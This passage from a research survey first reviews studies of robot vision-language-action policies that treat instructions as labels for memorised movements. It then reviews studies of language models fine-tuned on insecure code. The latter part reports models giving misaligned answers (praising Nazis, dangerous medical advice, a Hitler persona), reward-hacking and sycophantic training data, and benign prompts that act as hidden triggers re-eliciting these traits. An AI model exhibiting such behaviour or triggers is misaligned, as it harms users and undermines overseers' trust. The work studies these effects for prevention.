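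In a small direct test, Fang and colleagues trained π₀.₅ on a real arm with 20 recordings of a main task in each scene and zero, one or two recordings of each alternative. In 40 trials, ten on each of four alternative tasks, it succeeded 3 times with no recordings of the alternatives, 8 times with one of each and 22 times with two. With guidance as well, the totals were 8, 20 and 30. Two recordings without guidance did slightly better than one with it. The extra recordings also taught the model the movements, so the gain didn't come only from better attention to the words.

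Researchers can also generate the alternatives, as they have for driving. In *CAST*, a vision-language model generates another instruction for a recorded scene and a simple command such as "turn left". A second policy, trained on simple commands, generates the movement. If four simple commands are equally common in a scene and each instruction implies exactly one, the instruction gives at least two bits of information about the movement.

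Glossop and colleagues compared two otherwise identical VLAs, one trained with these additions and one without. On a real robot arm, the additions roughly doubled the success rate when other objects were in view and hardly changed it otherwise. We would expect this pattern if the additions taught the policy to use its instruction rather than to move better. Human judges accepted only about 70% of the generated labels for navigation.

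In *LangGap*, Hou and Zhao (2026) had less success with larger mixtures. They first tested π₀.₅ on 59 new tasks in LIBERO's scenes, and it completed 21.4%, compared with 93.8% of the original tasks. When only the destination changed, for example from the plate to the stove, it failed all 260 attempts.

Training on five of the new tasks and one original task raised success on those five from 0% to 28%. With all 40 original tasks in the mixture, success on the same five was only 4%. Both runs had the same number of training steps, so the policy trained much less on each new task in the larger mixture. A few ambiguous scenes in a big dataset may therefore have little effect on the policy unless training gives them extra weight.

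In *RoboFollow*, Guo, Xie and colleagues (2026) built training data in which the scene alone usually does not identify the task. The data contain 75 tasks in only six kinds of scene, with up to 16 tasks in each. Knowing the scene leaves an average of 3.78 bits of uncertainty about the task, compared with 0.88 bits for LIBERO. The researchers scored whether a policy went for the right object or place separately from whether it completed the movement.

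On trained tasks in two of the four test families, π₀.₅ chose correctly 99.1% and 100% of the time, but its scores fell to 16.0% and 16.6% when the instruction was empty. Such data can produce a policy that depends on its instruction. Not every model learned the tasks, however, and OpenVLA-OFT scored only 9.8% and 28.9% with the correct instruction.

The other remedies did not help here. In one family, LangForce chose correctly 65.1% of the time on trained tasks, compared with 67.9% for the same design without its objective. Guidance lowered the score of π₀.₅ from 93.6% to 55.9%, even with ω at only 1.2. Guo and colleagues explain that without words, a policy trained on 16 tasks per scene spreads its predictions over many movements, so subtracting those predictions adds mostly noise. Guidance suits policies that strongly favor one movement in each scene.

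The policies' dependence on language was also narrower than their scores on trained tasks suggest. When the researchers swapped the positions of objects but kept the instructions, π₀.₅ fell from 99.1% to 45.5% in the family that tests spatial relations, and π₀ fell from 98.2% to 0%. To imitate the recordings, both policies had to use the words, but they didn't have to connect them with the objects on the table.

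## Language instructions that select a memorised movement

*When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* describes the extreme case of using an instruction as a label, which is a lookup. Given a new instruction ℓ, the policy finds the most similar training instruction, k(ℓ), and makes the movement that went with it, whatever the scene s looks like:

π(a | s, ℓ) = π(a | k(ℓ))

A grounded policy instead works out what the instruction refers to, r(ℓ), finds it in the current scene, g(s, r(ℓ)), and acts on what it found:

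π(a | s, ℓ) = π(a | g(s, r(ℓ)))

If each instruction in the recordings comes with only one arrangement of objects, the recordings fit both rules. Under the lookup rule, where the instruction only selects a memorised movement, a task number would work as well as the instruction.

### A colour word that meant "down"

*Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tests three VLAs on a simulated coffee-making task in which the robot has to pick up one of two objects. The instruction names the object by position ("top" or "bottom") or by colour ("red" or "blue"). In training, "red" went with a downward movement, but in the test the red object was at the top. The table shows how often each robot grasped the correct object.

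| Model | "Top" | "Bottom" | "Red" | "Blue" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π₀.₅ | 65% | 50% | 70% | 35% |
| GR00T-N1.6 | 100% | 100% | 5% | 5% |
| Being-H0.5 | 100% | 30% | 95% | 45% |

The colour words did affect what GR00T-N1.6 did, but they triggered the old direction of movement. It scored 5% for both colours, whereas a robot that ignored its instruction and always took the same object would score 100% for one and 0% for the other. Its perfect scores for "top" and "bottom" are not evidence of understanding either, because a fixed movement for each of these direction words is correct in every layout.

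Being-H0.5 tended to take the upper object regardless of the request. π₀.₅ often stopped before grasping anything. The researchers hypothesise that it stopped because the word prompted a downward movement while the image prompted an upward one. All the rates are multiples of 5%, which is consistent with 20 trials per instruction, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

The robots had seen all the objects and locations in training and had practised reaching both places, so unfamiliar movements can't explain these errors. Damage to the vision-language model during fine-tuning can't explain GR00T-N1.6's errors either, because the researchers froze that model. They trained only the action layers and the layers connecting them to the model, so the link between "red" and "down" must have formed in those trained layers.

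In another task, the robots learned to pack a burger and then fries, or a burger and then a drink, and succeeded in 40% to 75% of trials. When asked to pack fries and then a drink, they succeeded in 0% to 15%. They typically failed because they reached for the burger first, as in every recording.

### Performing a different trained task

*When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* examines what a robot does when it fails a task. The researchers ran a fine-tuned π₀.₅ 381 times in LIBERO's simulated scenes, changing the verb, object or destination in the instruction, or moving the objects. A person watched and labelled each run. In 52% of runs the robot performed the original task, in 15% another task from its training, and in 1% a mixture of trained tasks. In 27% it did, or nearly did, what the changed instruction or scene required. In 4% it showed no coherent movement. A second person labelled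 117 of the runs and agreed with the first on 91% of them about whether the robot had fallen back on trained behaviour.

Switches to another trained task were most common in the Goal suite, where all ten tasks share a scene. When the researchers changed several parts of an instruction at once, 21 of 30 runs ended in a different trained task.

To find out how the policy chose these tasks, the researchers examined the internal features that π₀.₅'s action expert reads. For 45 Goal runs in which the robot had performed the wrong trained task, they computed the features for the altered instruction and, with the same image, for each of the ten training instructions. In 34 runs, the training instruction with the closest features was the one for the task the robot performed. Random guessing would pick that instruction in four or five runs, and comparing only the wording of the instructions picked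 it in 22. Inside the network, the altered instruction was thus close to a trained one, much as the lookup rule predicts, and overlapping words explain only part of this.

To test whether the features cause the behaviour or only correlate with it, the researchers ran the policy on one task while continually replacing its features with those from another. In 109 of 200 runs, the arm ended up closer to the other task's object, which never happened in the control runs. The replacement features came from a different image as well as a different instruction, so in a further test, on recorded frames from a real arm, they replaced the instruction and visual features separately. Replacing only the instruction features redirected the predicted movement in about three quarters of 48 cases, compared with about a fifth for the visual features.

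The policy was still using its cameras. In nine runs, the researchers kept the instruction the same but replaced the requested object with another one and shifted it by 10 cm. The robot picked up the wrong object at its shifted position every time, which it could not have done by replaying fixed coordinates.

The researchers also checked that the altered tasks were possible. On one set of tasks with a changed object name, a scripted program that knew the objects' positions completed 90 of 100 trials, while π₀.₅ completed 11%. The tasks were therefore possible, but they may have required movements that were unfamiliar to π₀.₅. A policy that cannot make the requested movement might fall back on one it knows, and an observer could not distinguish this from ignoring the changed name.

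They also found a bug in the released code of LIBERO-PRO, the benchmark on which APT had done much better than π₀.₅ when the instruction named a different object. The code scored the policy on the new task but still gave it the old instruction. With the bug fixed, π₀.₅ averaged 26% across the four suites, up from 1% in the APT comparison, so the bug may explain the 1%. In later tests on three of the suites, reported in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, APT completed 30.9% of the changed tasks and π₀.₅ completed 29.6%.

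### Making the label insufficient

More recordings of the usual kind hardly help. *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* increased the share of the LIBERO data it used from 25% to 100%, but success with swapped objects or changed tasks stayed at least 34 percentage points below success on the ordinary tasks.

Their remedy is to record the same instruction in scenes that require different movements. They mirrored the simulated scenes along with the arm's path, and kept the attempts that succeeded. They put each recording and its mirrored counterpart in the same training step. Average success rose from 36% to 59% when objects had swapped places, and from 21% to 28% when the tasks had changed.

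On a real arm, a policy trained on 400 recordings from one layout succeeded in 3 of 40 trials with objects in new positions. A policy trained on 400 recordings spread over four layouts succeeded in 30, and pairing the recordings in training raised this to 35.

The policy mainly learned to distinguish what varied in the training data. In one group of tests, the instruction named a new destination. The robot put the bowl in its old place in 29 of 30 runs before the remedy and in 3 afterwards. When the instruction named a new object, the robot usually still picked up the bowl, because every training instruction for those scenes had been about the same bowl. The scene must also show which movement is right. Mirroring one suite from front to back made the images look too similar, and success on the ordinary tasks fell from 94% to 24%.

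### The scene shortcut and the instruction shortcut

*Seeing Is Not Reaching* names the two errors that VLAs made when asked for a different object in a familiar scene. The models went either to the location of the original task (a scene shortcut) or to where the requested object had been in training (an instruction shortcut).

Moving the requested object can't distinguish between them, because both lead to the object's old place. The table shows where six VLAs first closed the gripper after each kind of change, in 100 or 200 trials each.

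| Policy | New request: place of original task | New request: requested object's old place | Object moved: its old place | Object moved: the object itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| TurboVLA | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| SmolVLA | 83.5% | 15% | 100% | 0% |
| π₀-FAST | 1.5% | 95.5% | 99.5% | 0% |
| π₀ | 0% | 98.5% | 98.5% | 0% |
| π₀.₅ | 18% | 78.5% | 60.5% | 21% |

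π₀.₅ was the only policy that ever reached the moved object, but it still usually went to the old place.

The researchers then measured the networks' attention weights, which determine how much each part of the input draws on every other part. In π₀.₅, the weight from the words for the object to the image region containing the moved object was 6.4 times the average. In the four other policies they measured, it was between 0.8 and 1.5 times the average. So π₀.₅ appeared to have located the object, even though its arm usually went elsewhere.

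Attention alone doesn't show whether the policy uses that location. In π₀.₅, an instruction can affect the movement by two routes. On the grounding route, information from the words enters the image features, which the action expert then attends to. On the direct route, the action expert attends to the words themselves. The researchers blocked each route by setting the relevant attention weights to zero, leaving the image and instruction unchanged.

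Each condition had 200 trials with the object moved, and the count of reaches to the object excludes any that a memorised position could explain. The intact policy reached the object 29 times. It never did so with the grounding route blocked, so it had been using the object's location. Blocking the direct route instead raised the count to 64 and reduced grasps at the object's old position from 119 to 61, so the direct route had been sending the arm to the old position.

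A further experiment shows more clearly that the direct route can carry a label. The researchers gave the action expert an instruction for a second object while the image features still received the original request for the orange juice. In 16 of 50 trials, the arm went to where the second object had stood in training. It never went there when both routes received the original instruction.

In the original scenes, the robot reached the object in 249 of 250 trials with the direct route blocked and in 213 with the grounding route blocked. Either route was usually enough when the object was in its usual place, so training did little to favour one over the other.

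### Strengthening one route and removing the other

At each step of flow matching, π₀.₅ predicts a direction v. The researchers' correction, pathway-separated guidance, also computes this direction with each route blocked. The change that this causes is the route's contribution, v_g for the grounding route and v_d for the direct route. The robot then follows

v + 5·v_g − v_d

Suppose that positive numbers point to the object's new place and negative numbers to its old one. The policy predicts −1, but would predict −2 with the grounding route blocked and +0.5 with the direct route blocked. The grounding route therefore contributes v_g = +1 and the direct route v_d = −1.5, and the corrected direction is −1 + 5 + 1.5 = +5.5. Fang and colleagues' guidance instead amplifies the whole instruction. If the two contributions add up, the instruction contributes −0.5 here, and amplifying it pushes the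 arm further towards the old place. This happened with a moved can of alphabet soup, which the robot reached in 21 of 50 trials without the guidance and only 5 with it.

Across the ten Object tasks with moved targets, pathway-separated guidance raised the share of trials in which π₀.₅ reached the object from 22.0% to 52.6%, and task success from 16.6% to 40.8%. Success on the ordinary LIBERO tasks fell slightly, from 96.7% to 95.2%. Some of the test trials overlapped with those used to choose the weights, but success still rose from 13.9% to 28.2% on trials with different tasks and starting states. Guidance makes each prediction take about one and a half times as long.

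These results are also the best evidence that unfamiliar movements don't explain π₀.₅'s failures. The researchers didn't retrain the policy or tell it where the object was, so it must already have been able to make many of the movements it had failed to make. This is less clear for long distances. When targets in the Goal suite were moved by more than 30 cm, the correction raised the reaching rate from 24% to 50% but the success rate only from 6% to 13%.

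### What to do and how to do it

*Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes instructions that specify a task, such as "put the carrot on the plate", from those that specify how to do it, such as "grasp the carrot by its green end". The instructions discussed so far are of the first kind. A policy that treats each instruction as a task label has no obvious use for one about how to grasp the carrot.

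They tested five VLAs on simulated pick-and-place tasks in two settings. In the offline setting, they collected failed attempts and had a vision-language model watch each video and write a correction, such as moving the gripper further to the right before closing it. They checked 50 corrections by hand and found that 44 identified the real cause of the failure. They then reran each attempt with the correction, with an inverted version of it (such as moving left instead of right), or with only a new random seed.

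Over 684 failures, the new seed alone led to success 20.9% of the time, the correction 10.2% and the inverted correction 8.2%. None of the five models did significantly better with the correction than with the inverted one. A neutral sentence asking the robot to follow its instruction led to success 19.7% of the time, so the added length didn't explain the corrections' low success rate. The random seed didn't explain it either, because corrections combined with the new seed succeeded only 10.8% of the time.

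In the online setting, a second vision-language model monitored the robot and generated advice during the attempt. When it intervened only after it detected a failure, average success changed by about one percentage point. When it generated an instruction for every step, success fell by 12.9 points for the three general models and by 17.0 for LangForce and InstructVLA, two models designed to follow instructions better. The offline results are stronger evidence because the online advice could have been wrong.

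Park and colleagues suspected the cause was the usual practice of attaching one sentence to a whole recording. The sentence stays the same while the arm approaches, grasps and lifts, so it can identify the task but not the current movement. They kept the recordings and added a description of the movement in each segment, such as moving down over a spoon until the gripper is level with it. They then compared the paths the robots took under each correction and its opposite. Models trained with the added descriptions moved in the requested direction in 84% of cases. Models given the same training without them did so in 53% of cases, and chance is about 50%.

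The corrections still didn't reliably help the robots succeed. Among the newly trained models, corrections rescued 12.1% of failed attempts, while a new seed rescued 14.4%. Following "left" or "down" may also require only another label, because either word can select a direction of movement, as "top" did in the coffee task.

Results on a harder benchmark, SIMPLER-IN, support this reading. Its instructions tell the robot to grasp a particular end of a carrot, put a spoon on a particular half of a towel, or reach around a barrier that the camera can't see. In the carrot and towel tasks, a robot that ignores these details would still comply about half the time. The newly trained models complied in 35% of successful carrot attempts and 44% of successful towel attempts. They could probably make the required movements, since the robots ended up at both ends of the carrot and on both halves of the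 towel. Such details rarely appeared in the training sentences, which mostly described directions. No model went around the barrier, but that detour was also an unfamiliar movement, so the failure doesn't show that the models misunderstood the words.

### The right target and the wrong movement

The strongest evidence for partial intent-level structure is that π₀.₅ connected the name of the moved object to the object's new place in the image. Blocking this connection eliminated the reaches that a memorised position could not explain. A lookup from sentences to movements would not use the new location. A robot can therefore represent part of its task correctly and still act on a memorised movement.

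This structure is limited because an object's location is only part of what the person giving the instruction wants, and because π₀.₅ didn't locate every object equally well. For a bottle of barbecue sauce, the attention from its name was little stronger on the bottle than elsewhere, and the correction didn't improve reaching when the bottle swapped places with another object. The same correction raised reaching only from 0% to 1.2% in the older π₀, whose attention didn't follow moved objects, so similar failures can have different causes inside the network.

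The comparison between π₀ and π₀.₅ suggests that newer models can do better. In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, both started from the same vision-language model and finished training on the same LIBERO recordings. Their attention already differed before that last stage, so the difference probably came from the general robot training in between. But not every newer model does better. On the 381 runs with altered instructions or scenes, GR00T-N1.7 did what the change required in only 14%, about half as often as π₀.₅.

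There is less evidence about model size. In the test of six policies, OpenVLA-OFT, with about 7 billion parameters, never reached a moved object, while π₀.₅, with about half as many, sometimes did. The two differ in too many other ways to isolate the effect of size. *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* compares versions of one vision-language model. The 8-billion-parameter version scored 27.5% on locating things in images, and the 2-billion version scored 6.0%. The questions were about still images, however, and the researchers didn't test whether a robot built on the larger version would follow instructions better.

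One comparison varied the preparatory training data for robot policies of the same size. Adding image-and-text data to the robot recordings raised the average number of consecutive tasks completed in an unfamiliar CALVIN scene from 3.86 to 4.09 out of five. On LIBERO, the success rate was 96.3% without the extra data and 97.2% with it, but a policy with none of this preparatory training reached 97.4%.

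## Fine-tuned language models: when the stated request changes what is learned

In a robot dataset, the instruction describes the recorded movement, so researchers can hardly change one without changing the other. With language models, the same code can be a harmful answer to one request and exactly what another request asked for. Researchers can therefore keep the demonstrated outputs, change only the stated purpose, and check whether the model generalises differently.

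Developers often adapt a pretrained language model by supervised fine-tuning, which is behaviour cloning on text. Each example consists of a prompt x and a response y, and training adjusts the model to

minimise −Σᵢ Σₜ log p(yᵢ,ₜ | xᵢ, yᵢ,₁, …, yᵢ,ₜ₋₁)

where yᵢ,ₜ is token number t of response i (a token is a word or part of a word). This is the conditioned objective from the driving and robot cases, with the next token as the action. The prompt contains both the observation, such as a programming task, and the condition, such as a sentence about what the code is for. Developers often put the condition in a system prompt, a text that comes before the user's message.

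### The same code under two requests

Betley and colleagues made such a comparison in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), Dubiński, Betley and colleagues describe the experiment and repeat it with newer models.

In the first dataset, users ask for help with Python tasks, and the assistant writes code with security flaws without being asked to and without a warning. The second dataset has the same responses, but the users ask for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class on secure coding. The third is a control, with the prompts from the first dataset and safe code. (For scale, a later variant by Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, contains 6,000 insecure examples.)

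The test consists of eight open-ended questions unrelated to code, including how to make a quick buck, what the model would wish for, and what it thinks about women and men. Dubiński's team sampled 100 answers to each question and had another language model score them for alignment and coherence.

GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, gave misaligned answers 20% of the time after training on the unrequested insecure code, and 65% of the time when the questions resembled coding tasks. Some answers praised Nazis or gave dangerous medical advice, though the training data contained neither. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) lists GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model, as the most affected. In the original tests, training on the safe code or on the insecure code requested for a class did not produce broad misalignment.

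The stated request therefore changed what the models generalised from identical responses, but it made little difference to whether they learned the demonstrated behaviour. Tan and colleagues found that models trained on the classroom version still wrote insecure code about as often as the others.

Betley and colleagues suggested that a request for flawed code explains the response without implying that the assistant has bad intentions. Without the request, the response fits a character who harms users, and a model can reduce its training error by becoming more like that character in general.

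The repeat experiment complicates this. GPT-4.1 models trained on the classroom version gave almost no misaligned answers to the plain questions, but 7.1% of their answers were misaligned when a note about preparing class materials surrounded each question. The models trained on safe code stayed near zero with or without the note. For GPT-4o, the figure with the note was only 0.3%.

### Asking for the unwanted trait

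Two groups independently turned this effect into a training method in October 2025, and both papers are called *Inoculation Prompting*. The method adds an instruction requesting the unwanted trait to the training prompts, keeps the training responses unchanged, and removes the instruction at test time.

Tan and colleagues first trained GPT-4.1 models on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters, with the system prompt "You always speak in Spanish". The models later answered in English, often in capitals. Tan and colleagues then added the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to three datasets that cause broad misalignment, including one of insecure code. Misaligned answers almost disappeared, but the models still wrote insecure code without the prompt.

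In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested the method on datasets that teach a useful skill along with a bad habit. They also measured how strongly each candidate prompt brought out the bad habit before training. The last column gives the correlation between that strength and how well the prompt worked as an inoculation.

| Training data | Model | Unwanted trait | Correlation |
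|---|---|---|---|
| Code that hard-codes the answer to a test | Mixtral Instruct | Passing only the visible test | 0.57 |
| Reviews scored higher if they mention ambiance | Llama 3 8B Instruct | Relying on the mention of ambiance | 0.90 |
| Maths answers to users who are always right | Gemma 2B Instruct | Agreeing with wrong answers | 0.57 |
| Persuasive but toxic Reddit replies | Qwen 2 7B base | Harassment | 0.69 |

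In all four settings, suitable prompts reduced the unwanted trait and largely preserved the skill. The wording could matter a great deal. In the maths setting, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than the same sentence with "Respond" in place of "Behave".

Suppressing a bad habit also doesn't teach the model what to do instead. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* reports that, in a rebuilt version of the maths test, inoculation prompting rarely led models to correct the user's mistake.

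### How a constant prompt can have an effect

A prompt that never varies carries no information, so the information bound from the driving and robot cases gives no reason to expect any of this. The effect must come from the pretrained model, which already responds to such requests.

Suppose a model must choose between flawed and safe code. Before training, it picks the flawed code with probability p = 0.01 when the prompt doesn't request it and p = 0.9 when the prompt does. Training on the flawed code minimizes the loss −log p, whose gradient with respect to the difference between the two options' scores has size 1 − p. The first training step therefore pushes the model towards flawed code with a strength of 0.99 without the request and 0.1 with it.

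Wichers and colleagues describe the end of training with a simple approximation:

T_after − T_before = k · (T_data − T_prompt)

T_before and T_after are the levels of the trait without the prompt, before and after training. T_data is its level in the training responses, and T_prompt is its level when the model is given the prompt before training. k is the fraction of the change learned with the prompt that remains when the prompt is removed.

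Two quite different prompts can produce the same result. Suppose the trait starts at 10 on a scale of 100 and is at 90 in the training data. A prompt that already elicits 70 leaves 20 points to learn. If all 20 carry over when the prompt is removed (k = 1), the trait ends at 30. A meaningless prompt elicits only 10 and leaves 80 points to learn, but if a quarter of them carry over (k = 0.25), the trait also ends at 30.

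Each model shows the requested trait at 90 when its exact training prompt is restored, so we can't tell from the trait's return which mechanism was at work.

### Two readings

On the first reading, the request explains the behaviour. The model can produce the training responses by doing what the prompt asks, so training has little reason to change the character it imitates elsewhere. This corresponds to a high T_prompt. On the second reading, the model learns the trait in full but ties it to the prompt, which corresponds to a low k. The prompt then works like the robot instructions that selected a memorised movement. In their pure forms, the two readings predict different results:

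| Test | The request explains the behaviour | The trait is tied to the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Train with an irrelevant fixed prompt | Trait spreads as usual | Trait is suppressed |
| Train with many rewordings of the request | Trait stays suppressed | Trait spreads more |
| Measure the wanted trait without the prompt | Mostly intact | Also weaker |
| Test with a harmless prompt in similar words | No effect | Trait returns |

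The original papers' results with irrelevant prompts support the first reading. Tan and colleagues wrote a placebo that closely resembled a working prompt but didn't mention errors in the code, and it didn't prevent misalignment. Wichers and colleagues found that irrelevant instructions, such as to avoid the language C#, were much less effective than requests to cheat on the tests.

A further experiment by Tan and colleagues gives the clearest evidence that a prompt's meaning affects what the model learns. They taught a small model that "Alice" answers in German and "Bob" in Spanish, then trained it on German answers with the prompt "You are Alice." The model still answered in Spanish as Bob. When they skipped the first stage, training on the same prompt and answers made the model answer in German as Bob too. The only difference was what the model already associated with the name. In a similar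 experiment with capital letters, however, "You are Alice" worked less well than asking for capitals directly.

Later replications found more support for the second reading. Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, reran seven of the published set-ups. In five, irrelevant system prompts or prefixes, such as a fact about Venus, suppressed some traits at least moderately. One set-up showed no suppression and one was inconclusive. For models trained on insecure code, using one neutral system prompt in training and a different one in testing was enough to reduce misalignment.

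Riché and Warncke also replaced the fixed inoculation prompt with thousands of rewordings. This eliminated the protection against misalignment in the insecure-code set-up and most of the protection in another. Fixed prompts often weakened the wanted trait too, and rewording usually restored it. These results fit the second reading, but they acknowledge that varied wording may also make it harder for the model to learn the intended association. They ran each condition only once and used weaker models than GPT-4.1. They conclude that both mechanisms operate, and that the first dominates when the method works well.

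The two sides also disagree about k. Wichers and colleagues measured it for eight traits, such as playfulness and brevity, and found it consistently close to 1. But their training and test prompts differed by only an adjective, which may have helped the training carry over. In a similar set-up, Riché and Warncke found that irrelevant prefixes partly or fully suppressed some traits, which requires a lower k.

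### Harmless prompts that bring the trait back

Tan and colleagues had already noticed that "You write secure code" could make an inoculated model misaligned. Dubiński and colleagues found the same with "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI", which had no such effect on the untrained model or on one trained on safe code. The first reading doesn't predict this, since neither prompt contains a harmful instruction.

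Their most extreme case uses a dataset with 90 answers that match Hitler's biography, mixed with 3,000 ordinary examples. The 90 questions share a formatting instruction. When a later question asked for that format, models trained without inoculation gave their name as Hitler 31% of the time. They then trained ten models with the system prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". When tested without the prompt, seven of the ten used the name in at most 1% of answers. With the prompt, the nine models where inoculation had worked used it in close to 100% of answers.

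The prompt doesn't mention Hitler, so an untrained model would presumably not have claimed to be him. The model still had to learn nearly all of the behavior, and almost none of what it learned carried over, so k was close to zero. The prompt "Never adopt any unexpected characters" also brought the persona back at substantial rates. "When roleplaying, be funny!" restored it up to 90% of the time in some models and never in others. A different inoculation prompt, about a well-known person from the 20th century, suppressed the persona in every run, and only very similar prompts restored it.

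Similar wording doesn't fully describe these triggers. In *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026) trained small Qwen models on five kinds of harmful advice with the "malicious, evil" prompt. The 7-billion-parameter models gave misaligned answers 1.2% of the time without a system prompt and 48.1% with the training prompt. They then compared the model's internal state just before it answered under many other prompts with its state on the training examples.

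This internal similarity predicted how strongly a prompt brought back the misalignment, with a rank correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.67 for the similarity of the texts. In a second experiment, on answers in capital letters, the correlations were 0.90 for internal similarity and −0.24 for text similarity. Kwon and colleagues note that their evidence is only correlational.

What a prompt means to a model can still differ from what it means to a person. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), researchers taught models an invented word that marked a special environment. After the models were fine-tuned on risky advice, prompts that negated the inoculation often still triggered misaligned behaviour.

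### Supplying the trait without a request

In *Inoculation Adapters*, Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained a model without a request. They first trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights, on data that showed only the unwanted trait. They froze it and kept it attached while a second adapter learned the task, then discarded the first one. Their method is relevant to whether the model has to understand the situation, as one might suppose if a request works by explaining the behaviour.

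The second adapter learned less of the unwanted trait, although no text had stated a purpose. So the benefit doesn't require explaining why the behaviour is acceptable. It may be enough that something else already produces the trait during training. In one test, the training data was French written in a cipher that the model could not produce on request. An inoculation prompt failed to stop the model from learning the cipher, but the adapter method succeeded, and the model still learned French.

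The basic version also left fewer and weaker surprising triggers than a prompt did. But it preserved less of the wanted trait on average over nine set-ups, and the uncertainty in these averages is large.

### Making the boundary clearer

Anthropic has used inoculation prompts in training its Claude models. Dubiński and colleagues report that MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reduced broad misalignment from cheating on tasks by 75% to 90% by using such prompts during reinforcement learning. Those tests left out the training prompt, so they don't show how much misalignment returns when the prompt is present.

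In reinforcement learning, a model trains on its own outputs. Dubiński and colleagues imitated this by having GPT-4.1 generate wrong answers to trivia questions under an inoculation prompt, then training it on those answers with the same prompt. Harmless and opposite prompts no longer triggered misalignment. The exact prompt still triggered it in 11.6% of answers, compared with 21.6% after training on another model's outputs.

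That prompt is a request for wrong trivia answers and truthful, helpful replies to everything else. The misaligned answers therefore violated it, which supports the second reading even though the wording was identical to that used in training.

Another model, DeepSeek-V3.1, gave misaligned answers 3.1% of the time under the exact prompt when its training responses included reasoning, and 6.3% of the time when the researchers removed the reasoning from the same responses. The reasoning may help by stating that the user wants a wrong answer, as the first reading suggests.

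Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues, in *Don't Inoculate Everything*, trace the unexpected triggers to using one prompt for all the training data. Nothing in such data shows that the unwanted trait should be absent under other prompts. To fix this, they find some examples without the trait and train on them under varied prompts, including neutral ones and negations of the inoculation prompt. In their main version, these examples are 5% of the data, and they repeat them to fill a quarter of the training examples.

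The prompt now gives up to 0.81 bits of information per example about whether the unwanted trait will appear, instead of none. Researchers working on driving achieved something similar by pairing each scene with several commands. Across five set-ups, the unwanted trait appeared under harmless prompts about as rarely as in models trained only on safe examples, and the models kept more of the wanted trait. Using a single neutral prompt for the safe examples helped less than using varied prompts.

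The exact inoculation prompt still triggers the trait, by design. Dymkiewicz and colleagues made the prompt a less reliable trigger by also pairing it with some safe responses, and this did not make the trait more common under other prompts.
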